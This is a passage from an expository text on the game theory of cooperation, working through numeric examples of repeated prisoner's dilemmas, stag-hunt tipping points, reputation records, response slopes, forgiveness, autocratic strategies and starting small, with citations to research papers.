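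The share of stag hunters needed for stag hunting to spread also depends on who meets whom. In *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018), players compare their payoffs with a competitor's, and one variant of the model always includes that competitor among their partners. A stag hunter compared with a hare hunter then has at least one partner who hunts hare. If a hare is worth 0.4 of a stag and everyone has four partners, the required share rises from 40% to about 53%.

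Meeting one's own kind has the opposite effect, which is how a small cluster of reciprocators can gain a foothold among defectors. Skyrms describes a model, developed with Robin Pemantle, in which this matching arises by itself. Hunters learn from experience whom to hunt with, and stag hunters end up hunting together. If partnerships change faster than strategies, imitation then slowly turns the hare hunters into stag hunters. With random pairing, however, a population in which almost everyone hunts hare returns to hunting only hare, and small random changes of strategy leave the hunters chasing hare nearly all the time. That last result depends on the payoffs, since Skyrms's hunters need a 3/4 chance of a willing partner, far more than Ann does.

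### A stricter threshold for patience

If Ann has no idea which strategy Ben will choose, she might treat the two as equally likely. Reciprocating is then the better bet if the tipping share is below 1/2. Game theorists say that it is risk dominant. Setting p* equal to 1/2 gives

δ* = 2c/(b + c),

which is the stricter threshold that Mermer and colleagues compare with grim trigger's.

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the threshold for any prisoner's dilemma. Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection, T the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, and S the payoff of the cooperator whom the partner betrays. Then

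δ* = (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

They started from five axioms about how a rule for choosing between equilibria should behave, not from a fifty-fifty guess. Under one axiom, rescaling everyone's payoffs should not change which equilibrium the rule chooses.

Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, obtain the same threshold by comparing a cooperative equilibrium directly with always-defect. They justify considering only this comparison by noting that always-defect is the only completely safe equilibrium, and that grim trigger does at least as well as any other cooperative strategy, whether the partner always defects or cooperates. The comparison is still their choice, because John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general definition of risk dominance covers only finite games and, as Blonski and Spagnolo explain, doesn't carry over to infinitely repeated ones. Harsanyi and Selten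 also ranked an equilibrium with higher payoffs for everyone above a risk-dominant one. This ranking would make S irrelevant, and players would cooperate whenever cooperation was an equilibrium. Harsanyi later reversed the ranking and put risk dominance first.

The reason to include S, the payoff to a betrayed cooperator, is that a player who is unsure of the other may receive it in the first round. S does not appear in the condition δ ≥ c/b because that condition describes two players who are already sure of each other and never betray each other. Suppose S falls from −1 to −3 and the other payoffs stay at 3, 2 and 0. Cooperation is still an equilibrium from δ = 1/3, but δ* rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and at δ = 0.8 the tipping share rises from 1/8 to 3/10.

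Laboratory evidence favours the stricter threshold. Mermer and colleagues cite two sets of experiments in which cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma rose to very high levels only above it. These results don't prove that players reason about tit-for-tat or grim trigger, however. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, shows that above δ* there is also an equilibrium in a strategy called Semi-Grim, which survives imperfect monitoring and small disturbances to payoffs. Semi-Grim players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and randomise if only one player cooperated. Despite the paper's title, the response slope is positive, since a partner's cooperation always makes a Semi-Grim player more likely to cooperate next. The strategy doesn't distinguish the player who cheated from the one who was cheated.

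The threshold may also change when players can communicate before they choose. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, proposes a different critical discount factor for this case and finds that it predicts behaviour in experiments where the other thresholds make different predictions.

### Complementarity in payoffs, complementarity from responses

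In other prisoner's dilemmas the single round may have some complementarity of its own. When players choose between tit-for-tat and always-defect, the total is

(R − T + P − S) + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ).

The bracketed term comes from the stage-game payoffs, and the rest comes from the players' responses to each other. The bracketed term is zero in the donation game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is −1, so the players' choices to cooperate are strategic substitutes in a single round. At δ = 0.8 the responses add 8, which brings the total to 7, so the players' choices between reciprocating and defecting are strategic complements over the repeated game.

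More complementarity can make cooperation safer or riskier, depending on which payoff changes. Lowering S from −1 to −3 raised the bracket from 0 to 2 and the total at δ = 0.8 from 8 to 10, but it also raised the tipping share. It increased complementarity only by making cooperation worse against a defector. If the extra complementarity came from a smaller temptation T instead, the tipping share would fall.

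The same problem appears in two games that Mermer and colleagues borrowed from Potters and Suetens (2009), one with complements and one with substitutes. The payoffs for mutual cooperation, the one-round equilibrium and the best defection against a cooperator do not differ between the games, so the ordinary critical discount factor is 0.56 in both. But a cooperator whose partner defects this way gets 5.89 under complements and 10.71 under substitutes. After reducing each game to two actions, they calculate a δ* of 0.870 for complements and 0.518 for substitutes. On this measure, a fixed pair should find full cooperation harder when the payoffs are complements.

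### Changing partners and simple records

Reciprocity creates complementarity between Ann and Ben because each can gain later cooperation by cooperating now only if the other reciprocates. In a large society where people meet someone new each round, any reward for Ann's cooperation has to come from strangers who know something about her past.

*Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) studies records that reflect only a person's own past actions, as ratings do on some online marketplaces. Payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gains an extra g, and a player who cooperates with a defector loses l. Payoffs are complements if g < l and substitutes if g > l. The donation game is the boundary case, with g = l = c/(b − c).

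Suppose Ann should cooperate with people who have good records and defect against the rest. A recorded defection has to reduce her future payoff by more than g, her immediate gain from defecting against a cooperator, or she would defect against partners with good records. The reduction also has to be less than l, her immediate gain from defecting against a defector, or she would cooperate even with known defectors to protect her own record. Since the record shows only what she did, the reduction is the same whoever her partner is, so it can meet both conditions only if g < l. The complementarity therefore has to come from the stage game, because responses to a simple record can't create it as responses to a particular partner do. In the donation game, where g = l, Ann can at best be indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

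Clark and colleagues model how much cooperation such records support in a population where newcomers with clean records replace people who leave, and where the system sometimes records cooperation as defection. Two people cooperate if both are in good standing, meaning that each has fewer than K recorded defections. If K is too low, errors soon spoil most people's records, and if it is too high, someone with a clean record can defect for a long time without consequence. When lives are long and errors rare, a suitable K supports cooperation if g < l/(1 + l), and the share of people in good standing can reach l/(1 + l). With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, that share is about 71%, so both partners are in good standing and cooperate in about half of all meetings.

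These populations can also have tipping points. With K = 2, an 80% chance of surviving each round and a 2% error rate, the share of the population in good standing settles at about 99% if everyone begins with a clean record, but at about 65% if everyone begins with a bad one.

*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) finds that more elaborate rules do better, supporting nearly full cooperation if there is complementarity and either g < 1 or l > g + g². When g ≥ 1, this requires some people to cooperate for a time even with known defectors. They then fall into bad standing more slowly, so others meet fewer defectors. If g ≥ l, always-defect is the only equilibrium in which everyone strictly prefers to follow the rule, however long or detailed the record of a person's own actions.

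That result depends on the record omitting how each partner behaved. If the record includes this, others can tell a justified defection from an unjustified one, and how much a player later loses by defecting can again vary with the partner. Clark and colleagues show that cooperation is then possible in any prisoner's dilemma, including those with substitutes, when players' lives are long and errors are rare.

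It also depends on players being unable to tamper with their records. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, lets players delete entries, as a firm might by persuading customers to remove bad reviews. A player can then always keep today's record, so cooperating is worthwhile only if it makes the record substantially more valuable. A record can improve that much only a limited number of times, so players who expect very long lives almost never cooperate. For shorter lives, deletion reverses the role of complementarity. Players with the best possible records have nothing left to gain and defect, so cooperation requires newcomers to be more willing to cooperate with these defectors than with one another. They are more willing only if they give up less by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator, which is true when actions are substitutes. Pei shows that if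 actions are complements, players who can delete entries always defect in every equilibrium that survives small private differences in payoffs.

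## How strongly partners respond, and what mistakes do

Within a single relationship, the effect of one change in investment depends on how strongly each partner responds to the other. Suppose Ann and Ben each invest a fixed amount plus a multiple of what the partner invested in the previous round. If x is Ann's investment and y is Ben's,

x(t+1) = a₁ + r₁y(t) and y(t+1) = a₂ + r₂x(t),

where a₁ and a₂ are the fixed amounts and r₁ and r₂ are the response slopes.

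### The multiplier

If Ann gives one extra unit in a single round, Ben gives r₂ extra units in the next, and Ann then gives r₁r₂ extra units. Every further round trip multiplies the extra investment by r₁r₂, so it shrinks if r₁r₂ is less than 1 and grows if r₁r₂ is greater than 1.

If both slopes are 0.8, their product is 0.64. Ann's extra investments are then 1, 0.64, 0.41 and so on, and Ben's are 0.8, 0.51, 0.33 and so on. These add up to 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.78 units from Ann and 0.8/(1 − 0.64) = 2.22 units from Ben. The same multipliers apply if Ann permanently raises her fixed amount by one unit. Her investment per round eventually settles 2.78 units higher, and Ben's 2.22 units higher.

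The two slopes don't have to be equal. If Ann answers each unit with 1.2 units but Ben answers with only 0.5, her push fades because the product of the slopes is 0.6, which is less than 1.

When the product is exactly 1, the effect of a push never fades. This is why investment kept climbing when Ann and Ben matched each other's changes unit for unit. Ann had permanently raised her fixed amount by 1, and each round trip added another unit to both investments.

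André and Day (2007), in *Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy*, classify pairs of linear response rules by the same product. When the product is between −1 and 1, the partners' investments settle where the two response lines cross. When it is above 1, the crossing point is unstable, and investments end up at the edge of the possible range. When it is below −1, investments cycle indefinitely, which can happen only if one partner gives less after receiving more.

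### A starting level that divides growth from collapse

Suppose both players start at the same investment level, x, and follow the rule x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 1. If they start at 5, they stay there, since 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5. If they start anywhere else, their distance from 5 grows by a fifth each round. If investment can't go below 0 or above 10, they reach one of these limits in nine rounds.

| Rounds after the start | Starting at 6 | Starting at 4 |
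|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.20 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 6.44 | 3.56 |
| 3 | 6.73 | 3.27 |
| 6 | 7.99 | 2.01 |
| 8 | 9.30 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 |

The same pair using the same rule can therefore spiral up or down depending on where it starts. The rule x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 1 also has a resting point at 5, but under this rule the starting level makes no lasting difference. Players drift to 5 whether they start at 4 or 6.

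One generous partner may not be enough to get a pair across the dividing line. Suppose Ann starts at 6 and Ben at 4. Under the steeper rule, Ann invests 3.8 and Ben 6.2 in the second round, then Ann invests 6.44 and Ben 3.56 in the third. When players move at the same time, their moves form two separate chains of replies. Ann's first move determines Ben's second, which determines Ann's third, while Ben's first move starts the other chain. The chain that starts with Ann's 6 climbs to 10 and the one that starts with Ben's 4 falls to 0, so each player ends up alternating between investing 10 and investing 0.

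### When investing more pays

A strong response can carry a push a long way without making it worthwhile for Ann to start one. In the linear game, an extra unit costs her c now and brings r₂ extra units from Ben in the next round, each worth b. She gains if

δr₂b ≥ c.

Later echoes don't affect this condition. Each round trip repeats the same exchange on a different scale, so as long as δ²r₁r₂ is below 1, the whole chain is worth

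(δr₂b − c)/(1 − δ²r₁r₂).

With b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and both slopes at 0.8, Ann gains 1.16 from the first exchange and 2.41 from the whole chain. Her own slope affects the size of the gain but not its sign, so whether either partner should invest depends on how strongly the other responds.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, find the same threshold for players who choose between cooperating and defecting in an endless game without discounting. If Ben's slope is above c/b, Ann's average payoff rises when she becomes more likely to cooperate after either of his moves. If it is below c/b, her payoff falls, and at exactly c/b she is indifferent. Unless the slope is exactly c/b, her best response is therefore to cooperate always or never, as *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021)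 also concludes.

### Partners who sometimes copy

Van Cleve and Akçay (2014), in *Pathways to social evolution*, derive a similar condition for a population with two types of player. One type prefers to cooperate and the other to defect, but in each round every player has a probability ρ of copying the partner's last move instead of following that preference.

Suppose ρ = 0.5, b = 3 and c = 1. When a player who prefers cooperation meets one who prefers defection, the first cooperates in 2/3 of rounds and earns 1/3 a round, while the second cooperates in 1/3 of rounds and earns 5/3 a round. Two players who prefer cooperation earn 2 each a round, and two who prefer defection earn nothing. Preferring cooperation therefore earns a player 1/3 more a round, whether the partner prefers cooperation (2 − 5/3) or defection (1/3 − 0).

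In general the gain is (ρb − c)/(1 + ρ), which is positive when b/c > 1/ρ. This is the condition δrb > c with no discounting (δ = 1) and slope r = ρ. There is no tipping share because Van Cleve and Akçay's two types respond equally strongly and differ only in what they do when they aren't copying. The choice between tit-for-tat and always-defect has a tipping share because those strategies differ in how strongly they respond, which creates the complementarity.

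Complementarity returns if two cooperators produce something extra together. Without this extra, partners at ρ = 0.25 respond so weakly that preferring cooperation lowers a player's payoff by 0.2 a round against either type. If mutual cooperation gives each player a bonus of between about 0.24 and 1.25, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which preferring cooperation raises a player's payoff only against others who prefer it. With a larger bonus, it raises the player's payoff against everyone.

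Kinship can also make up for weak responses, because relatives tend to share the same preference. With ρ = 0.25 and b/c = 3, Van Cleve and Akçay's formula requires a relatedness of 1/11, less than the 1/8 between first cousins. Adding relatedness to responsiveness would slightly underestimate the requirement, since a responsive player also bears the cost of responding to a relative's extra cooperation.

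### Smooth responses and trigger threats

With diminishing returns, the incentive to invest depends on the value of the last unit. Ann gains from a small increase if δrB′(x) ≥ C′(x), where B′ and C′ are the marginal benefit and marginal cost. For B(x) = 4√x and C(x) = x, this becomes 2δr/√x ≥ 1, so two partners with slope r can support investment up to

x = 4δ²r².

A trigger threat supports up to 16δ² in the same game. The efficient level is 4.

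| δ | Slope 0.5 | Slope 0.8 | Slope 1 | Trigger threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.44 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.07 | 3.24 | 12.96 |

The trigger strategy supports more investment because if Ann cuts hers by any amount, she loses everything Ben would have given her later. A partner who matches her cuts withdraws only the last units of his investment, which are worth the least to her. At an investment of 4, the last unit yields 1, compared with an average of 2 per unit.

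A steeper response would support more investment but make cooperation less stable. Marginal benefit equals marginal cost at the efficient level, so the slope needed to hold investment there is 1/δ, whatever the exact benefits and costs. This is above 1 whenever players discount the future. At δ = 0.8, for example, it is 1.25. A slope above 1 is why investment collapsed in the earlier example, when Ann cut from 4 to 3 and Ben replied with 2.85. With smooth responses of this kind, impatient partners can't both sustain efficient investment and recover from small cuts.

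André and Day leave out discounting by assuming that the relationship lasts long enough for the opening rounds not to matter. Their stability condition is that the slope times the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. Under this condition, a slope of 1 goes with efficient investment, and a weaker slope goes with less investment. In the game above, a slope of 0.5 goes with an investment of 1. Many pairs of slope and investment satisfy the condition, so it doesn't determine by itself which slopes evolve.

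### Why tit-for-tat cannot shake off a mistake

For equal partners in the linear game, the two requirements together give a range for the slope:

c/(δb) ≤ r < 1.

If the response slope r is below the range, players do better by not investing, and if it is 1 or above, the effects of mistakes don't die out. The range exists only if δ is greater than c/b. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, it runs from 0.37 to just under 1. Within the range, mistakes do more damage when the slope is higher. After one player accidentally gives a unit too little, the pair gives 1/(1 − r) fewer units in total, counting the original mistake. This is 1.7 units when the slope is 0.4 and 20 when it is 0.95.

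Tit-for-tat has a slope of exactly 1, so it gives the strongest incentive to cooperate that a player can create in the donation game, but the effect of a mistake never fades. When two players both use it, their moves form two separate chains of replies. If Ann defects by accident, one chain switches to defection while the other stays cooperative, so the players take turns defecting until another mistake. That mistake may restore the first chain or break the second. If players make the wrong move 1% of the time, each chain is cooperative only half the time in the long run, so each player cooperates in only half of all rounds. Making mistakes rarer lengthens the periods of both cooperation and defection without changing this average.

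### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability g, so its slope is 1 − g and the pair loses an average of 1/g acts of cooperation per mistake. The table shows how much this matters when 1% of moves are mistakes.

| Chance of forgiving (g) | Slope | Acts of cooperation lost per mistake | Rounds in which each player cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no limit | 50% |
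| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 91.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 96.8% |
| 0.63 | 0.37 | 1.6 | 98.4% |

A small amount of forgiveness produces most of the improvement. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the upper limit is forgiving 63% of defections, at which point the partner does equally well by cooperating or defecting. If Ben forgave 80%, Ann could defect in every round and average 2.4, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation.

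Forgiving right up to the limit is risky. Wolfe and Plotkin study a population of learners who adjust their strategies in whatever direction most improves their payoffs. If everyone learns at the same speed and the population becomes slightly too forgiving, it never returns to generous tit-for-tat. In simulations where learning speeds vary, it does return, because slow learners keep their strong reciprocity while others abandon theirs.

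When players can choose how much to invest, they can forgive by giving a little more than their partner last gave. In *The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wahl and Nowak (1999) look for cooperative linear rules that can resist defectors when players make errors. The successful rules open with a high offer, then offer more than the partner did in the previous round, and offer full cooperation only to a partner who does the same. If the maximum investment is 10, the rule 2 + 0.8y, where y is the partner's last investment, responds this way. If both players use it and one accidentally cuts to 5, the replies are 6, 6.8 and 7.44, and they continue back towards 10.

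Such a rule is useful even without errors because it also raises the contributions of partners who start low. *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma* attributes the success of generosity to this rise towards efficient contributions and finds that adding noise makes no difference. The two models allow different sets of strategies, so comparing them doesn't show how much of generosity's advantage comes from repairing mistakes.

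Partners can also respond slowly. André and Day describe players who open at the efficient level and then, each round, move a fraction γ of the way from their own last investment towards their partner's. Suppose Ben misreads Ann's investment as one unit lower than it was. If γ is 1, he cuts his own by a full unit, and the two then take turns investing one unit less for ever. If γ is 0.1, he cuts by 0.1, and both settle 0.05 below their old level. André and Day argue that errors favour slow adjustment because a slow player responds to lasting trends and smooths out temporary noise.

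Slow adjustment weakens the incentive to invest when players are impatient. If Ann permanently raises her investment by one unit, Ben eventually matches the full increase. But with δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the discounted value of his response is only 0.47 units for each unit she gives, compared with 0.9 if he copied her at once. With b = 3 and c = 1, that is still enough to make her increase worthwhile. The small shifts caused by errors also don't reverse themselves, so the pair's common level can drift as errors accumulate.

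### How win-stay, lose-shift recovers

When both players use win-stay, lose-shift, a single round of mutual defection repairs a mistake without random forgiveness. If Ann defects by accident, she defects again because the move gave her a high payoff, while Ben switches to defection because he did badly. Both then get a low payoff and return to cooperation together. Under tit-for-tat, Ann would return to cooperation immediately, just as Ben began to retaliate.

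A persistent defector can exploit this readiness to cooperate after mutual defection. Against always-defect, a player using win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every second round, so the defector averages 1.5 per round with b = 3. That is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, but always defecting yields more than mutual cooperation if b is less than 2c.

LaPorte and colleagues report conditions that cover both win-stay, lose-shift and generous tit-for-tat when there is no discounting. Players must keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, and they must be likely enough to retaliate when only the partner has defected. Specifically, the chance of retaliating must be at least

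- c/(b − c) times the chance of cooperating after both have defected, and
- c/b times the chance of cooperating after defecting against a cooperator.

With b = 3 and c = 1, a player who always cooperates after mutual defection therefore has to retaliate at least half the time when betrayed. If b is 1.5, the first condition would require a retaliation probability of 2, which is impossible, so win-stay, lose-shift fails. Generous tit-for-tat still works if it forgives no more than a third of defections.

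The repair also fails if players take turns to move. After Ann defects by accident, Ben switches to defection and Ann then switches to cooperation. Ben has now done well by defecting, so he defects again. From then on, the moves repeat as two defections followed by one cooperation. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that when errors are possible, every stable cooperative strategy based only on the previous round of the alternating game must randomise after mutual defection. None of these strategies is evolutionarily stable.

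*Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* compares strategies in the same kind of game with noise. A strategy called Forgiver makes up more than half the population at the cooperative equilibrium in every scenario studied. Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift also limit exploitation by defectors, but they do worse because they can't correct errors.

### Every equilibrium among reactive strategies

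The incentive condition also makes it possible to list all the equilibria in which both players use the same rule and respond only to the partner's last action. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) does this for any finite number of actions. It assumes that future payoffs are not discounted and that the game is additive, meaning that each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on their own action and a part that depends on the partner's.

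The test compares what each action earns if a player uses it in every round. In a donation game, this is the average benefit of the partner's reply minus the cost of the action. In equilibrium, all the actions that the players use with each other must earn the same amount, and no other action may earn more. Players must also reply to these actions only with actions from the same set. If these conditions hold, no opponent can gain by deviating, even one who remembers many rounds.

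With only cooperation and defection available, there are three classes of equilibrium.

| Actions in use | Chance of cooperating after cooperation | Chance of cooperating after defection | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cooperation | 1 | at most 1 − c/b | at least c/b |
| Only defection | at most c/b | 0 | at most c/b |
| Both | c/b higher than after defection | any that allows this difference | exactly c/b |

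Tit-for-tat belongs to the first class if it opens with cooperation. These are Nash equilibria, but they may not be subgame perfect because their threats may not be credible.

Lesigang and colleagues then add a moderate action that costs 0.5 and gives the partner 2, while full cooperation costs 1. If full cooperation gives the partner 3, two full cooperators earn 2 each. A player who drops to the moderate action saves 0.5, so the partner's reply has to be worth at least 0.5 less on average. Dropping to defection saves 1, so the punishment has to be larger, with a reply worth at least 1 less on average.

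Mutual moderate cooperation, which earns each player 1.5, can also be an equilibrium. In simulations where players imitate successful strategies, Lesigang and colleagues find that rules supporting moderate cooperation are the most common when full cooperation gives relatively little. When full cooperation gives 3, these rules are still the hardest for random mutants to displace, even though both players would earn more by cooperating fully. As the benefit of full cooperation increases further, rules supporting it take over. Rules in which all three actions earn the same are the easiest to displace.

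### Fixing the relation between payoffs

A player can use a response rule called an autocratic strategy to enforce a linear relationship between their own average payoff and their partner's, whatever the partner does. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed this in 2012 for games with two actions, and *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (McAvoy and Hauert, 2015) extended it to graded investment.

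The simplest kind, an equaliser, fixes the partner's payoff. Without discounting, Ben can do this by choosing each investment so that its benefit to Ann equals the cost of her last investment plus a constant. With B(x) = 4√x, C(x) = x and a constant of 3, he replies to an investment of 0 with 0.56, which gives Ann a benefit of 3. He replies to an investment of 1 with 1, which gives her a benefit of 4 minus her cost of 1, so she averages 3 in both cases.

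Other autocratic strategies fix a relationship between the two players' payoffs. The table shows four that Ben could use in the linear game with b = 3, c = 1 and a maximum investment of 1. He invests either everything or nothing, and the probability that he invests everything depends on Ann's last investment.

| Ben's strategy | Chance of investing after Ann invests 1 | Chance of investing after Ann invests 0 | Slope | What Ben enforces |
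|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1 | 0 | 1 | Equal payoffs |
| Extortionate | 5/7 | 0 | 5/7 | Ben earns twice what Ann earns |
| Generous | 1 | 2/7 | 5/7 | Ben falls short of 2 by twice as much as Ann |
| Equaliser | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Ann earns 1 |

The fair strategy here is tit-for-tat. Against the extortionate strategy, Ann does best by investing fully in every round, since Ben's slope is well above c/b. She then averages 1.14 and Ben 2.29. The generous strategy has the same slope and differs only in its fixed amount. As a result, when two extortionate players meet, their investment dwindles to zero, while two generous players return to full investment after a mistake. With discounting, Ben can enforce one of these relations only if δ is at least as large as the slope and he chooses a suitable opening move.

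McAvoy and Hauert find that Ben can enforce such relations using only two levels of investment, even if Ann can choose any level in between, though he still needs a reply to every level she might choose. With diminishing returns, using only the extremes can also be wasteful. In one of their examples, the maximum investment is 2, and an investment of s costs 2s and yields 5(1 − e^(−2s)). Two generous players who both invest the maximum earn only 0.91 each per round, while they would each earn 2.39 by investing about 0.8. Mutual generosity is then not an equilibrium, because either player can raise both payoffs by changing strategy alone. A generous strategy's target can't exceed what the players earn when both invest the maximum, so it can't be 2.39.

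## Why partners may start small or pay up front

If Ann and Ben know each other's incentives and their payoffs never change, they have no reason to build up slowly. If they can sustain an investment level in round 10, they can also sustain it in round 1, and starting there earns them more than the gradual climbs that Kamihigashi and Furusawa found. Starting small makes sense only if early rounds differ from later ones, as they do when the partners don't yet know each other's type or can't take investments back.

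### Testing an unknown partner

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who choose the stakes of their relationship together. Each then decides, over time, whether to cooperate or betray. Neither knows at first whether the other gains from lasting cooperation.

A simplified version shows what a small first stake achieves. The payoffs of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 are multiplied by a stake, which is s in the first round and 1 in every later round. Ann is patient, with a discount factor of δ = 0.8. Ben is equally patient with probability p. Otherwise his discount factor is 0.2, too low to sustain cooperation. Ben is just as unsure about Ann, and each stops cooperating for good if the other defects.

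Ann gives up s by cooperating in the first round. If Ben is patient, this leads to cooperation from the next round on, worth 10 then or 8 today, so she cooperates if s ≤ 8p. With a full first stake of 1, p must be at least 1/8, the tipping share for δ = 0.8. If p is 0.05, she can still cooperate at a stake of up to 0.4. However pessimistic she is, she can cooperate if the stake is small enough. Watson's companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999), likewise finds that good types can cooperate no matter how little they trust each other initially.

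The first stake can also be too small. An impatient Ben might give up s by cooperating in round 1 so that he can betray Ann at the full stake in round 2. That betrayal earns him 3 if she is patient, so its average value to him today is 0.6p, and he will wait for it if s is below that. With p = 0.05, any first stake between 0.03 and 0.4 leads patient players to cooperate and impatient ones to betray immediately, so partners who both cooperate in round 1 know they can trust each other.

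Within that range, the best stake depends on p, the share of partners who are patient. Each unit Ann stakes in the first round earns her 2 if Ben is patient and loses her 1 if he isn't, so her expected gain per unit is 3p − 1. If fewer than a third of partners are patient, she should choose the smallest stake that still exposes the impatient ones. If more than a third are patient, she should open at the full stake.

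The types also separate quickly in Watson's most efficient equilibria. They separate more slowly in the equilibrium that survives a strong renegotiation condition, which in effect lets the partners rewrite their plan as they go.

A partner may also start small because it doesn't know whether the other is able to do the work. In *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, a firm uses a trial order or pilot project to find out whether a foreign supplier can handle a large one.

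### When a cheat can find a new partner

In *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, Ghosh and Ray (1996) consider people who can leave a partner and start again with someone who knows nothing of their past. This tempts even patient players to cheat. If every new pair cooperated fully from the start, someone who cheated each partner and moved on would earn 3 a round, compared with 2 for staying and cooperating.

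Starting again therefore has to leave a player worse off than staying with an established partner. Cheating that partner gains the player 1 immediately. With δ = 0.8, a new relationship has to be worth at least 1/0.8 = 1.25 less than an established one to cancel that gain. The slow start that everyone goes through also punishes cheaters by imposing this loss. Opening at a stake of 0.375 is enough, since the new relationship is then worth 8.75 and the established one 10.

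But if Ann and Ben know that they are both patient, they gain by skipping the slow start while everyone else keeps to it. Every other pair has the same incentive. Once every pair skips it, a cheat loses nothing by starting again with a new partner, and cooperation collapses.

Ghosh and Ray's solution depends on some people being short-sighted and always cheating. Suppose only 20% of those looking for a partner are patient. A full first stake then has an expected first-round payoff of −0.4, so new pairs keep starting with a small test to protect themselves.

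Now suppose that 70% are patient. A full first stake has an expected payoff of 1.1, so pairs want to skip the test. If they all do, someone who cheats every new partner can expect 2.1 a round, or 10.5 in total, while a patient person who cooperates can expect only about 8.8. Cooperation from the first round fails because there are so few cheats that starting again with a new partner is still attractive. In Ghosh and Ray's *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (2023), when enough people are short-sighted, the best arrangement for society is one that no pair wants to change.

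### Two rounds with unequal stakes

A small first stake can help even when the relationship lasts only two rounds. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, explain a model that Andreoni and Samuelson published in 2006. In each round, each player can keep a stake of x or give it up so that the partner receives 3x. This is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, except that x is added to every payoff. The stakes for the two rounds add up to 10, and the question is how to divide that total between them.

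Suppose one player in five uses tit-for-tat and the rest care only about money. The money-minded players always defect in round 2. Cooperating in round 1 costs them the first stake, x₁, but earns them three times the second stake, x₂, if their partner plays tit-for-tat. They cooperate in round 1 if x₁ ≤ 0.2 × 3x₂, which means a first stake of no more than 3.75. The table shows the average player's gain compared with everyone defecting.

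| First stake | Second stake | Players cooperating in round 1 | Players cooperating in round 2 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 4% | 2.4 |
| 3.75 | 6.25 | 100% | 20% | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 100% | 20% | 7.2 |
| 1 | 9 | 100% | 20% | 5.6 |

Moving some of the stakes to round 2 gives selfish players a reason to cooperate in round 1, but moving more than necessary leaves less at stake in the round when everyone cooperates.

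In the full model, each player is willing to cooperate in a single round if the partner's chance of cooperating exceeds a personal threshold, which is below 0 for some people and above 1 for others. Cooperation in round 1 is therefore also evidence about the partner's threshold. A very large second stake weakens that evidence, because almost anyone will cooperate in round 1 when the first stake is trivial by comparison. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) says first-round actions then become "cheap talk". A larger second stake also makes the final defection more tempting. The second stake should therefore be larger than the first, but not by too much. In laboratory tests, joint payoffs peaked with roughly a third of the total in round 1.

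In the long relationship, the small stake was meant to make bad partners betray early, before they could do much harm. With only two rounds, there is little future cooperation to protect, and much of the benefit comes instead from selfish players imitating cooperative ones.

### When caution costs the pair

Small steps protect the person taking the risk, but this isn't always best for both partners. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) compares two repeated games between a sender, who decides whether to trust, and a receiver, who can honour that trust or betray it. In one game the sender can choose low, medium or high trust, while in the other only high trust is available. Some receivers always honour trust, and the rest will eventually betray it.

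In the baseline example, the sender earns 24 a round by not trusting, 56 if the receiver honours high trust, and 0 if the receiver betrays it. With δ = 0.75, all-or-nothing trust is worthwhile for the sender if at least 15.8% of receivers are trustworthy. Below that share, small steps can make trust possible, and both sides gain. Above it, the sender would trust fully if that were the only option, but usually still prefers small steps. This caution hurts receivers, and over part of this range they lose more than the sender gains.

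### Investments that partners cannot take back

Gradual growth can also make sense for partners who know each other perfectly. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) studies players who can raise their investment or hold it steady but never lower it. Disarmament is roughly like this if complex weapons are hard to rebuild. Ben can no longer punish Ann by withdrawing what he already gives, only by withholding further increases. The partners therefore can't reach the highest level in any finite number of steps, because neither would have any increases left to withhold.

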